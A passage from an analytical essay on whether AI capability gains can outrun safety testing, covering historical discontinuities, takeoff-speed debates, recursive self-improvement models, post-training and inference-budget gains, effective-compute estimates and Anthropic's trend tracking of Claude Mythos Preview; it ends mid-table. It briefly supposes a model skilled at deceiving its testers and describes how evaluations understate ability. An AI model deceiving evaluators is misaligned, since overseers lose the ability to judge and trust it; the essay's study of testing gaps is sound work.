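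| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

These sizes depend heavily on the measure and the assumed trend. The first telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper curve that fits British warships. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in energy per weight, but not clearly in explosive power per dollar.

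About 32% of the trends contained a large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts offers this only as a loose upper limit for similar technologies, because it deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even as an upper limit, the rate is hard to apply to AI, because the expected number of jumps depends on whether they are counted per year or per data point. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, and about 1.4% of new data points were such discontinuities. A technology that produced ten data points a year for a decade would be expected to have 0.01 large jumps at the yearly rate, but 1.4 at the rate per data point. AI developers set new records often, so the choice of rate makes a large difference, and the historical data doesn't establish which one to use.

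The ten-year cutoff is a bigger problem for a safety tester. If compute grows fourfold each year, a developer that retests after every fourfold increase does so annually. A jump equal to two years of progress would skip a whole testing interval, yet AI Impacts would not count it. A ten-year jump would equal the progress expected from a millionfold increase in compute. The group found no ten-year discontinuity in the two AI trends it examined, computer chess and image recognition. But Grace notes that one chess result in 2008 was four years ahead of its trend, and that AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, was a few years ahead of a very short trend.

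Google DeepMind's researchers cite historical base rates in support of approximate continuity. These rates suggest that a jump equal to a century of progress is unlikely in any given year, but they provide almost no evidence against a jump equal to two years of progress, which could be too large for a testing schedule to catch in time.

The history supports the distinction between narrow skills and general capability. Grace found that trends tracking a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. She also found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a developer that has just been surprised by a jump in capability should expect faster progress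 and test more often.

### Christiano's case and Yudkowsky's

The dispute over general capability is older than large language models. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces it to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, like agriculture or industry, with each invention helping people make the next. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more detailed case for gradual progress in 2018 and debated it with Yudkowsky in 2021.

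Christiano expects change to be gradual but still fast, with the world economy doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He argues that before anyone can build a very powerful AI, someone can build a slightly weaker one that is nearly as useful, and that companies will build it because it would be valuable and many of them are competing. These companies will already have found most of the easy improvements, so they are unlikely to have missed a huge one. He therefore expects AI to make human researchers much faster before it can do research alone, and each new system to enter a world that slightly weaker ones have already changed.

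Yudkowsky rejects the first premise. He argues that some abilities yield little until several parts are in place, and then yield a great deal. His favourite example is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans build rockets, so a fairly small biological change seems to have made a vast difference. He also doubts that competition finds every large improvement, since researchers can overlook a good idea for years. He expects regulation and slow adoption to limit the economic effects of weaker AI, so very powerful systems could arrive before economic growth has visibly changed. Finally, AI that improves AI might pass a point at which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, like a nuclear chain reaction.

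Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI companies try to make every model useful, and his argument depends on that selection pressure. This reply is strong for abilities that companies sell, such as programming, but weaker for dangerous abilities that nobody wants to sell. No company is competing to build the model that best deceives its testers, so competition gives no reason to think that the easy gains in deception have already been made. Such an ability might still grow gradually as a by-product of general skill, but that is a separate claim.

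The two men also disagree partly because they are discussing different quantities. Benchmark scores could rise smoothly while AI's economic effects arrive late and all at once, because businesses were slow to adopt it. The scores matter more for scheduling tests, because slow adoption would not stop a thief or a company's own staff from using a dangerous model.

Google DeepMind's researchers also argue that progress in general capability requires progress on many subproblems, which people work on in parallel, so sudden advances on some of them should average out. This argument is stronger the more independent the subproblems are. For example, if general capability is the average score on 100 skills, and each skill has a 10% chance of going from 0 to 100 points at the next scale-up, the expected gain is 10 points. If the skills are independent, the gain will usually be between 4 and 16 points.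 If they all depend on the same missing ability, there is a 90% chance of no gain and a 10% chance of a 100-point gain.

Real skills lie between these extremes. Ruan and colleagues found a main factor behind benchmark scores, which suggests that the skills share causes. This factor has risen steadily with compute within each model family, which is good evidence that those causes have not usually jumped. But the steady rise depends on developers continuing to use similar methods.

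### Thresholds and new methods

Several jumps in the historical list occurred because a gradually improving technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. But aeroplanes could not set a transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they could, in 1919, they crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks that years of ordinary progress in speed showed up in the transatlantic record all at once, when aeroplanes could fly far enough.

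Intercontinental missiles followed a similar pattern. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a high initial speed to cross an ocean, about 7,000 knots on the shortest route. The first missile that could make the crossing was therefore bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace argues that someone watching rocket speeds rise could plausibly have foreseen the jump.

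An AI agent could face a threshold of this kind when it repairs its own mistakes. Suppose a hypothetical agent is fixing a program with 50 faults, and each repair introduces a random number of new ones. If a repair introduces 1.05 new faults on average, the faults tend to multiply, and the agent has less than a 1% chance of ever finishing. If it introduces 0.95, the agent will finish after about 1,000 repairs on average. Reducing new faults by about 10% therefore changes almost certain failure into eventual success. A tester who checked only whether the program worked would see a jump, but one who counted new faults per repair would anticipate it.

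New training methods are harder to foresee, because an old scaling curve is little help in predicting the results of a method that nobody has tried. Similarly, before 1986, physicists thought the leading theory of superconductivity ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1987, a new class of materials raised the record above 90 kelvin. The average rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

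Even this case partly supports Christiano's view. The first of the new materials, found in 1986, superconducted at around 30 kelvin, and Grace considers it surprising mainly for theoretical reasons. The large jump came a year later, so researchers who understood the first discovery had some warning, although the record temperature had not yet risen far. An AI developer might get similar warning from a new method that gives ordinary scores with far less data or compute than usual. But developers can scale up a promising method in months, and a competitor may keep the first result secret.

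### When AI does the research

Automated AI research is the hardest case for this debate because it could make capability jump within a short period of calendar time even if scaling stays approximately continuous. How soon this might happen depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how advances in AI affect later advances. Its central quantity is *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Higher efficiency affects later discoveries directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. It also affects them indirectly, by making AI more capable and therefore more useful in research.

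The economists express each effect as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress becomes a *self-sustaining acceleration* if it keeps speeding up even when human labour and compute stay fixed. In their basic model, this requires

s + d·c > 1

where s is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the rate of discovery, d is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. If s is 0.4 and d·c is 0.5, the total is 0.9, and growth gradually slows. If d·c rises to 0.7, the total is 1.1, and growth accelerates. A small change in how much AI helps can therefore separate two very different futures. Full automation is not enough by itself, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

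To apply the model, the economists rearrange the condition into three terms they can try to estimate. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which gives a return to research of 1. Data from Epoch AI suggest that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional ECI point must then raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

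The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Early estimates of how much models like 3.7 Sonnet helped engineers were not clearly above zero. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

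The gap between 9% and 15% may be smaller than it looks, because the 9% is an average over the whole period. If AI gave no help during the first eight points and the entire fourfold gain came during the last eight, the recent figure would be 19%, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, the same calculation gives 9%. The threshold is also uncertain. In one estimate the economists list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. With research effort still tripling, this would lower the threshold to about 7%, although effort has probably grown faster recently as companies devote more computing power to AI researchers.

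These calculations do not show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, and nobody outside the companies has the data to measure how far away it is. The missing data include how much the companies spend on AI researchers and how fast their algorithms have improved since 2024. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

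There are good reasons to expect some accelerations to run out. AI may be able to improve only part of the training process. Suppose two necessary parts each use half the compute. Making one ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%, and making it infinitely efficient cuts the total only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a *growth spurt*. Limited data or computing power for experiments could also stop an acceleration, and some new algorithms may help only in larger training runs.

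A temporary spurt of progress could still disrupt safety testing. An improvement that halves the compute needed to reach a given capability doubles effective compute. If developers test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, that doubling takes them halfway to the next test on a logarithmic scale, and AI might find such an improvement in two weeks.

The acceleration might also be narrow. AI currently does best at research tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster. The economists expect progress to speed up first in fields such as software and mathematics, and perhaps later in others. A program can often check whether an exploit works, so hacking could plausibly accelerate along with those first fields while persuasion or laboratory skill lagged.

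Revenue from more capable AI could strengthen the feedback by paying for more chips and data. The calibration leaves this out, partly because the economists expect it to work more slowly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes economic feedback in a simple simulation. In it, fully automating software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity (unlimited growth in finite time) within six years. Like the 15% threshold, this result depends on assumptions that nobody has tested under such conditions.

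Even a much milder acceleration would matter to testers. In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong records gave 8%. If effective compute had been growing fourfold every six months, tripling the rate would make it grow fourfold every two months. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed half that time, one month, for assessing a single model.

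## Capability gains that training compute does not record

A safety team can fall behind even if AI research does not accelerate, because developers can make a model much more capable while adding almost nothing to its training compute. These gains cast doubt on two premises of the compute rule: that the compute measure reflects everything that changes capability, and that tests reveal what a model can do.

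### How a model improves after pretraining

A model that predicts text well may still be bad at applying what it learned. In *reinforcement learning*, the developer has the model attempt problems, scores the attempts (often with a program that checks the answers), and adjusts the parameters so that successful approaches become more likely. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At that ratio, tripling the compute for later training raises the total by only 2%.

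Developers can also improve a model without changing its parameters. They can give it tools, such as a web browser or a terminal. They can build *scaffolding*, which is ordinary software around the model that stores its notes, returns error messages to it, or divides a task among several copies. They can also let the model reason for longer or try again, which uses more inference compute.

Tools alone can greatly improve a model's performance. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on which models judge scientific ideas, accuracy on one family of tasks rose from near zero to about two-thirds when models could use tools on a fixed collection of evidence. A tester who had tried only the models without tools would have concluded that they could not do these tasks.

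### Gains in units of training compute

A better score in programming is hard to compare with a better score in mathematics. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts both into a *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with some technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the gain from the technique is C′/C.

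"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reports no new experiments and takes its numbers from published results. In one case, researchers fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. A second copy of the model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the researchers submitted the one the judge rated highest. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters did better than an ordinary fine-tuned model with 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The method therefore improved performance more than a roughly 26-fold increase in training compute did.

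Where no such pair of models existed, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from the slope of the scaling curve. A better way of training the judge raised one mathematics score by 8 percentage points, and using a model with about 200 times the pretraining compute raised it by 20. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the better training had the same effect as multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

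| Technique | Tested on | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Facts, mathematics, dates | More than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| LATS, scaffolding that explores and revises several solutions | Programming | More than 10 | None | 80 times |
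| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained judge | School mathematics | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | A range of benchmarks | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys techniques for improving models after their initial training. Most of these techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer that tracked only training compute and retested at every fourfold increase would have had no reason to retest after applying any of them.

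Some of the estimates are not believable. Fine-tuning on scientific papers and then taking a majority vote among many answers gave an estimated 1.2 million-fold gain on a set of hard mathematics problems, which Davidson and colleagues themselves think implausible. The measure becomes very large when extra pretraining barely helps on a task, because any improvement then corresponds to an enormous amount of compute. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best, and the gains from combined techniques probably overlap. The estimates still support the more modest claim that, on tasks a technique suits, a change that takes little compute can improve performance more than all the scaling between one test and the next.

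### Reasoning models and GPT-5

Around September 2024, developers learned to use reinforcement learning on a larger scale to produce *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1, an early reasoning model, on three tests of science and mathematics.

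The figure rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. It also combines the effects of two changes, since o1 was trained differently and used more inference compute per question. Even so, a tenfold gain is larger than any interval that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose in 2023 and 2024.

The clearest case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. A simplified version of the calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. If the new methods cut the pretraining needed for the same performance by a factor of ten, OpenAI could spend $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on further training. Total training compute would fall by a factor of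 about nine.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments, with competitors close behind. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which includes experiments and final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is therefore consistent with approximate continuity, which counts research effort among the inputs, but it is a counterexample to the narrower idea that the compute in a model's final training run shows whether the model is more capable than the last.

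GPT-5 was also part of a longer pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its training compute. A developer that started from GPT-4 and retested only when raw compute had grown fourfold would not have tested a model like o3. The companies' actual rules were better because they used effective compute and had other triggers.

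Epoch AI expected the pattern to end. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it reaches 100% after eight months, and from then on it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Raw training compute would then reflect these gains again, but still not those from tools, scaffolding and longer reasoning. A developer may also train a small model on text that a larger one generated, and it is unclear whether the larger model's training compute should count toward the small model's total.

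Pretraining compute still determines much of a model's potential. Zhang and colleagues estimated ceilings for the scores that fine-tuned public models reach at a given level of pretraining compute. They found that these ceilings rise with compute far more consistently than the scores of raw pretrained models, where a larger model often does worse than a smaller one. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they estimated a ceiling of 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. Developers can use such ceilings to judge what scores a model can reach with known methods, but a new method can raise the ceilings, as happened in mathematics.

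### What larger test budgets reveal

An *elicitation gap* is the difference between the ability a test shows and the ability a determined user could draw out. One common cause is that the tester stops the model too soon. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the size of this effect in 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

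Six of the models took five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with up to 100 tasks in each. They could use between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt and submit up to 999 answers. When the record of an attempt grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and carried on. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it learned only that the answer had been saved. The table gives the average gain over the budget that evaluators typically allow:

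| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

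The gains in software were small partly because the starting token budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is different, because increasing the budget 600-fold made almost no difference there. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

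The scoring was generous because a model got credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later switched to a wrong one. Solve rates on most benchmarks fell when only the first or last answer counted. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model was told which answers were wrong, and 9 points when it wasn't. Generous scoring may be realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked, but someone who follows a model's advice in a laboratory may wait weeks to find out.

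AISI also had results from 71 hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens, and all ten models tested were still improving at the limit. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. An average attempt at the full limit cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so the price would hardly deter a criminal. It is a bigger obstacle for testers, who have to repeat many tasks many times.

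Larger token budgets also increase the measured pace of progress. AISI had estimated that leading models' time horizon on its hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, doubled every 4.7 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If the 4.7-month trend steepened by the same proportion, the doubling time would be 2.9 months.

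For the most capable models, the larger budget raises the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, a gain that would take about 13 months at the older rate of progress. The 14-hour estimate needs caution because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the suite, which AISI puts at 12 hours.

The slope changes because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long takes a model about five to ten times as many tokens, even when comparing only the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones newer models have become able to do. An older model that gets stuck early gains less from a larger budget. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

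This is a problem for anyone who relied on the old scores, but the gains look fairly smooth. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the performance of seven models on two simulated networks rose linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, with no plateau. Testers might therefore be able to use runs with small compute budgets to predict the results of runs with large ones. AISI is working on such forecasts, and on ways to find the smallest budget beyond which more compute no longer helps a model solve harder tasks.

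Extra compute helps on only some tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of offensive hacking tasks, but did not meaningfully improve them on a benchmark in which agents investigate attacks. The investigating agents often used the extra budget for more searches after missing the crucial clue. Testers have to vary the budget to learn whether extra compute helps on a given task.

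### Estimating effective compute

Companies hoped to account for all these gains in the compute rule by measuring effective compute. On a graph of capability against training compute, better methods shift the curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the gain in efficiency, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows.

Researchers can measure the shift directly in small models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares how much compute a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters needed to reach the same loss with and without each improvement. Nobody does this for a leading model, because it would mean training an outdated model with many times the compute of the new one. The developer has to extrapolate the old curve instead.

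Suppose that at 10²⁵ FLOP the old method scores 40% and the new one scores 60%. If the old method gains 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, effective compute has grown tenfold. If it gains 10 points, effective compute has grown a hundredfold. If the old method would have levelled off at 55%, no amount of compute would bring it to 60%, so the growth in effective compute is undefined.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that the result also depends on the choice of test. Loss changes steadily, but it is little better than raw compute as an indicator of risk. It can also miss much of what reinforcement learning adds, because that training rewards correct answers rather than accurate prediction of text. Benchmark scores capture more of these gains, but they can jump suddenly.

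A developer must train a model before it can measure the model's effective compute. Before training, it knows only how many operations it plans to use, and has to guess how much its new methods will help. If they work ten times better than it guessed, measuring effective compute will reveal this only after the model exists. A compute rule was meant to help the developer predict when a dangerous ability would appear, and a quantity calculated from performance is not enough for that on its own.

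A developer could base its guess on past progress, but estimates of the rate differ enormously. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, collects three that roughly agree, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that matched earlier capabilities with less compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fits trends to the cheapest models that have reached each level of capability. The last column shows how soon better methods alone would bring about a fourfold increase in effective compute:

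| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Three estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | About 3 to 4 times | 12 to 16 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, lowest | 2 times | 24 months |
| The same comparison, median | 10 times | 7 months |
| The same comparison, highest | 400 times | 3 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | 4 months |

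The extreme estimates deserve little trust. *Rosetta Stone* calls its own method quite unreliable because it had so little data, and the MIRI estimate depends on weights its author chose subjectively. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, that test questions may have leaked into their training data, and that they are more likely to have had reasoning training. The author accepted the first two as limitations but suggested that reasoning training is algorithmic progress, as the transformer was, while granting that the comparison may be unfair if reasoning models trade inference compute for training compute. The estimate also concerns catching up to a level someone else has already reached. Developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's answers, which, as Davidson and colleagues note, cannot improve the strongest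 model.

Even perfect data would leave some disagreement, because there may be no single rate of progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the total gain in efficiency at about 3,360-fold over a period for which an earlier study had estimated 22,000-fold. The 3,360-fold figure applies to models as large as those of 2023. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold. Some improvements help much more at large scale, so a developer that tries them on small models will underestimate them. Progress was also uneven over time. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the measured gain came from a single change, the move from an older network design to the transformer. Evaluators who scheduled tests using the average yearly rate would have been unprepared for that jump.

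### Compute as a first filter

Regulators have the same problem and less information. Heim and Koessler describe a 2024 critique of compute thresholds in which Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, questions whether training compute tracks risk and warns that the thresholds may soon be obsolete.

Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is a "very crude proxy for risk", because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each link is loose. They defend its use on practical grounds. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing how the model works. A developer that cuts compute to escape the law ends up with a weaker model, unless its methods improve. Capability tests are more closely tied to risk, but they take much more work, a company can choose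 tests that make its model look good, and testing cannot begin until a model exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only to decide which models deserve scrutiny, and use tests and risk assessments to decide which safeguards those models need.

They would also count only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1%, and other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. They expected that improvements after pretraining would not let a model skip several generations of scaling, and suggested that regulators could leave a buffer of about tenfold for them. The tenfold gain from early reasoning models is smaller than several generations of scaling, but it would have used up the whole buffer at once.

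Estimates of training compute give Hooker some support. Davidson and colleagues cite a common estimate that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less than three times as much, they stayed below 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would not have covered either model.

If efficiency triples every year, a regulator that wants to keep covering equally capable models has to cut the compute threshold ninefold in two years. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to about 10²⁴. At the prices Heim and Koessler use, the cost of reaching the threshold would fall from $7 million to less than $1 million. Many small companies and university groups would then fall under rules meant for the largest developers.

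A compute threshold still seems a sensible way to decide which companies must test their models, provided regulators revise it and can add models that fall below it. Heim and Koessler's argument does not extend to using compute to decide when to retest a model. They recommend periodically repeating capability tests on improved versions of a model, which have the same pretraining compute as the original.

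### Gains after release

Some of these improvements come from outsiders, after the developer has finished testing. For example, outside researchers applied their method, LATS, to GPT-3.5, an existing OpenAI model, which then scored higher on a programming benchmark than GPT-4 did with basic prompting. GPT-4 had probably taken about ten times as much compute to train, so on this one benchmark the improvement exceeded the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy. The researchers made it without access to GPT-3.5's parameters.

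Researchers have also added dangerous skills more directly, by connecting models to tools. Boiko and colleagues connected several copies of GPT-4 to the web, hardware manuals and a liquid-handling robot, and the system planned and carried out chemical syntheses. A test of GPT-4 alone would not have shown how well it could run a laboratory with these tools.

An old model can also become more dangerous because running it gets cheaper. AISI puts the cost of an attempt with 50 million tokens at $10. If prices fell tenfold, the same $10 would buy 500 million tokens, which is more than three doublings of the token budget. If success keeps rising with each doubling, an attacker would succeed more often without any new technique.

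Davidson and colleagues conclude that developers should test with the best techniques available and still treat the result as a lower bound on what the model could do. They suggest applying safeguards before a model reaches the level developers consider dangerous, to leave room for later improvements. Developers may need less of this caution, they add, if they watch how customers use the model and can cut off risky applications. Monitoring and cutting off use work only while the developer controls access to the model. Once the developer has published the model's parameters, anyone can add new tools or training to a copy, and the developer can't see the result or withdraw the model.

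## Detecting a departure from trend, with Claude Mythos Preview as the test case

Because training compute misses so many sources of improvement, a developer may do better to track its models' results. If those results have long improved at a steady rate, a model that lands far above the trend calls for closer testing, whatever the cause. Anthropic began tracking its models this way in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It released the model only to selected organisations for defensive work, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety, describes it as a larger jump than most of the company's earlier releases.

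### Fitting two lines

Anthropic measures capability with its own version of the ECI, which it calls the AECI. Like the original, it uses an S-curve to relate a model's index value θ to its expected score on a benchmark of difficulty d:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer fits all these values together to the known scores. Anthropic used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Only a few tests and models link the two sets of data, so AECI values are not directly comparable with public ECI values.

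The estimate is least certain for the newest model, because most benchmarks are too easy for it. On an invented benchmark with d = 150 and a = 0.2, a score of 73% implies a capability of 155.0 and 74% implies 155.2, but 98% implies 169.5 and 99% implies 173.0. Near the ceiling, a difference of one percentage point, which might result from a few badly written questions, moves the estimate by 3.5 index points. To see how much the choice of benchmarks mattered, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of them. The error bars for Mythos Preview were quite large.

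To look for a bend, Anthropic plots its models' index values over time, counting only models that set a new company record. It picks one model as the breakpoint, fits one straight line to the earlier part and another to the later part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace didn't change, and 2 means it doubled. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

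The ratio varies this much because so few models came after the break. Suppose a company's index has been rising by 15 points a year. Two months after its last record, which was on the trend, a new model scores eight points higher. Small changes to this invented case have large effects:

| Case | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 48 | 3.2 |
| New model scores 3 points lower | 30 | 2.0 |
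| New model scores 3 points higher | 66 | 4.4 |
| New model arrives a month later | 32 | 2.1 |
| New model arrives a month earlier | 96 | 6.4 |
| Break placed one model earlier, at a model two months older | 31.5 | 2.1 |

The choice of date also matters for Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, two months after it released Opus 4.6, but its staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Dating Mythos Preview from 24 February would more than triple the later slope, but a fair comparison would also have to date Opus 4.6 from its first internal use.

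A model's distance above the old trend line is a steadier measure, because it doesn't involve dividing by a short interval. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April and conceded it was weaker than Mythos Preview. For that release, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above this line, or five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, or less than one month of progress.

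### A step or a steeper line

A model can score above the trend because progress has sped up or because of a one-time gain. If progress has sped up, later models will score increasingly far above the old trend, whereas after a one-time gain they will stay above it by a constant amount. Mythos Preview's score alone is not enough to tell which happened, but later models offer some evidence.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, which came out at the end of May, reports index values of 154.1 for Opus 4.7, 155.5 for Opus 4.8 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview, based on a reduced set of 11 evaluations. The two Opus models came out six weeks apart, so the gain between them is about 12 points a year, close to the old rate. The commentary *Opus 4.7 Part 1* takes Opus 4.7's place on the trend line as a sign that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its larger size. It adds that Anthropic probably evaluated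 Mythos Preview after a longer delay than its other models.

Neither Opus model affected the slope ratio, because the calculation includes only models that set a new record. This is a weakness if the ratio is used as an alarm, because it would stay between 1.86 and 4.3 until a model stronger than Mythos Preview arrived, no matter how many ordinary models Anthropic released.

Mythos 5 came out in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers it and Fable 5, which has the same parameters but extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's abilities in AI research are on the expected trendline and that it is only modestly better than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The earlier trendline would have risen by about 2.3 points since April, so Mythos 5 was still at least 3.5 points above it unless it scored lower on the index than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's expected trendline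 therefore presumably took Mythos Preview into account. The sequence looks more like a single step than a lasting doubling of pace, though two large models are limited evidence.

### Anthropic's trend and the industry's

A company can depart from its own trend simply by catching up with its competitors. *How good is Mythos?*, a statistical analysis written about a month after the announcement, therefore compares Mythos Preview with leading models from all developers. It estimates the model's public ECI in three ways:

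| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of the industry trend |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that Epoch AI uses and Anthropic reported | 160.35 | 1 (range −1 to 3.7) |
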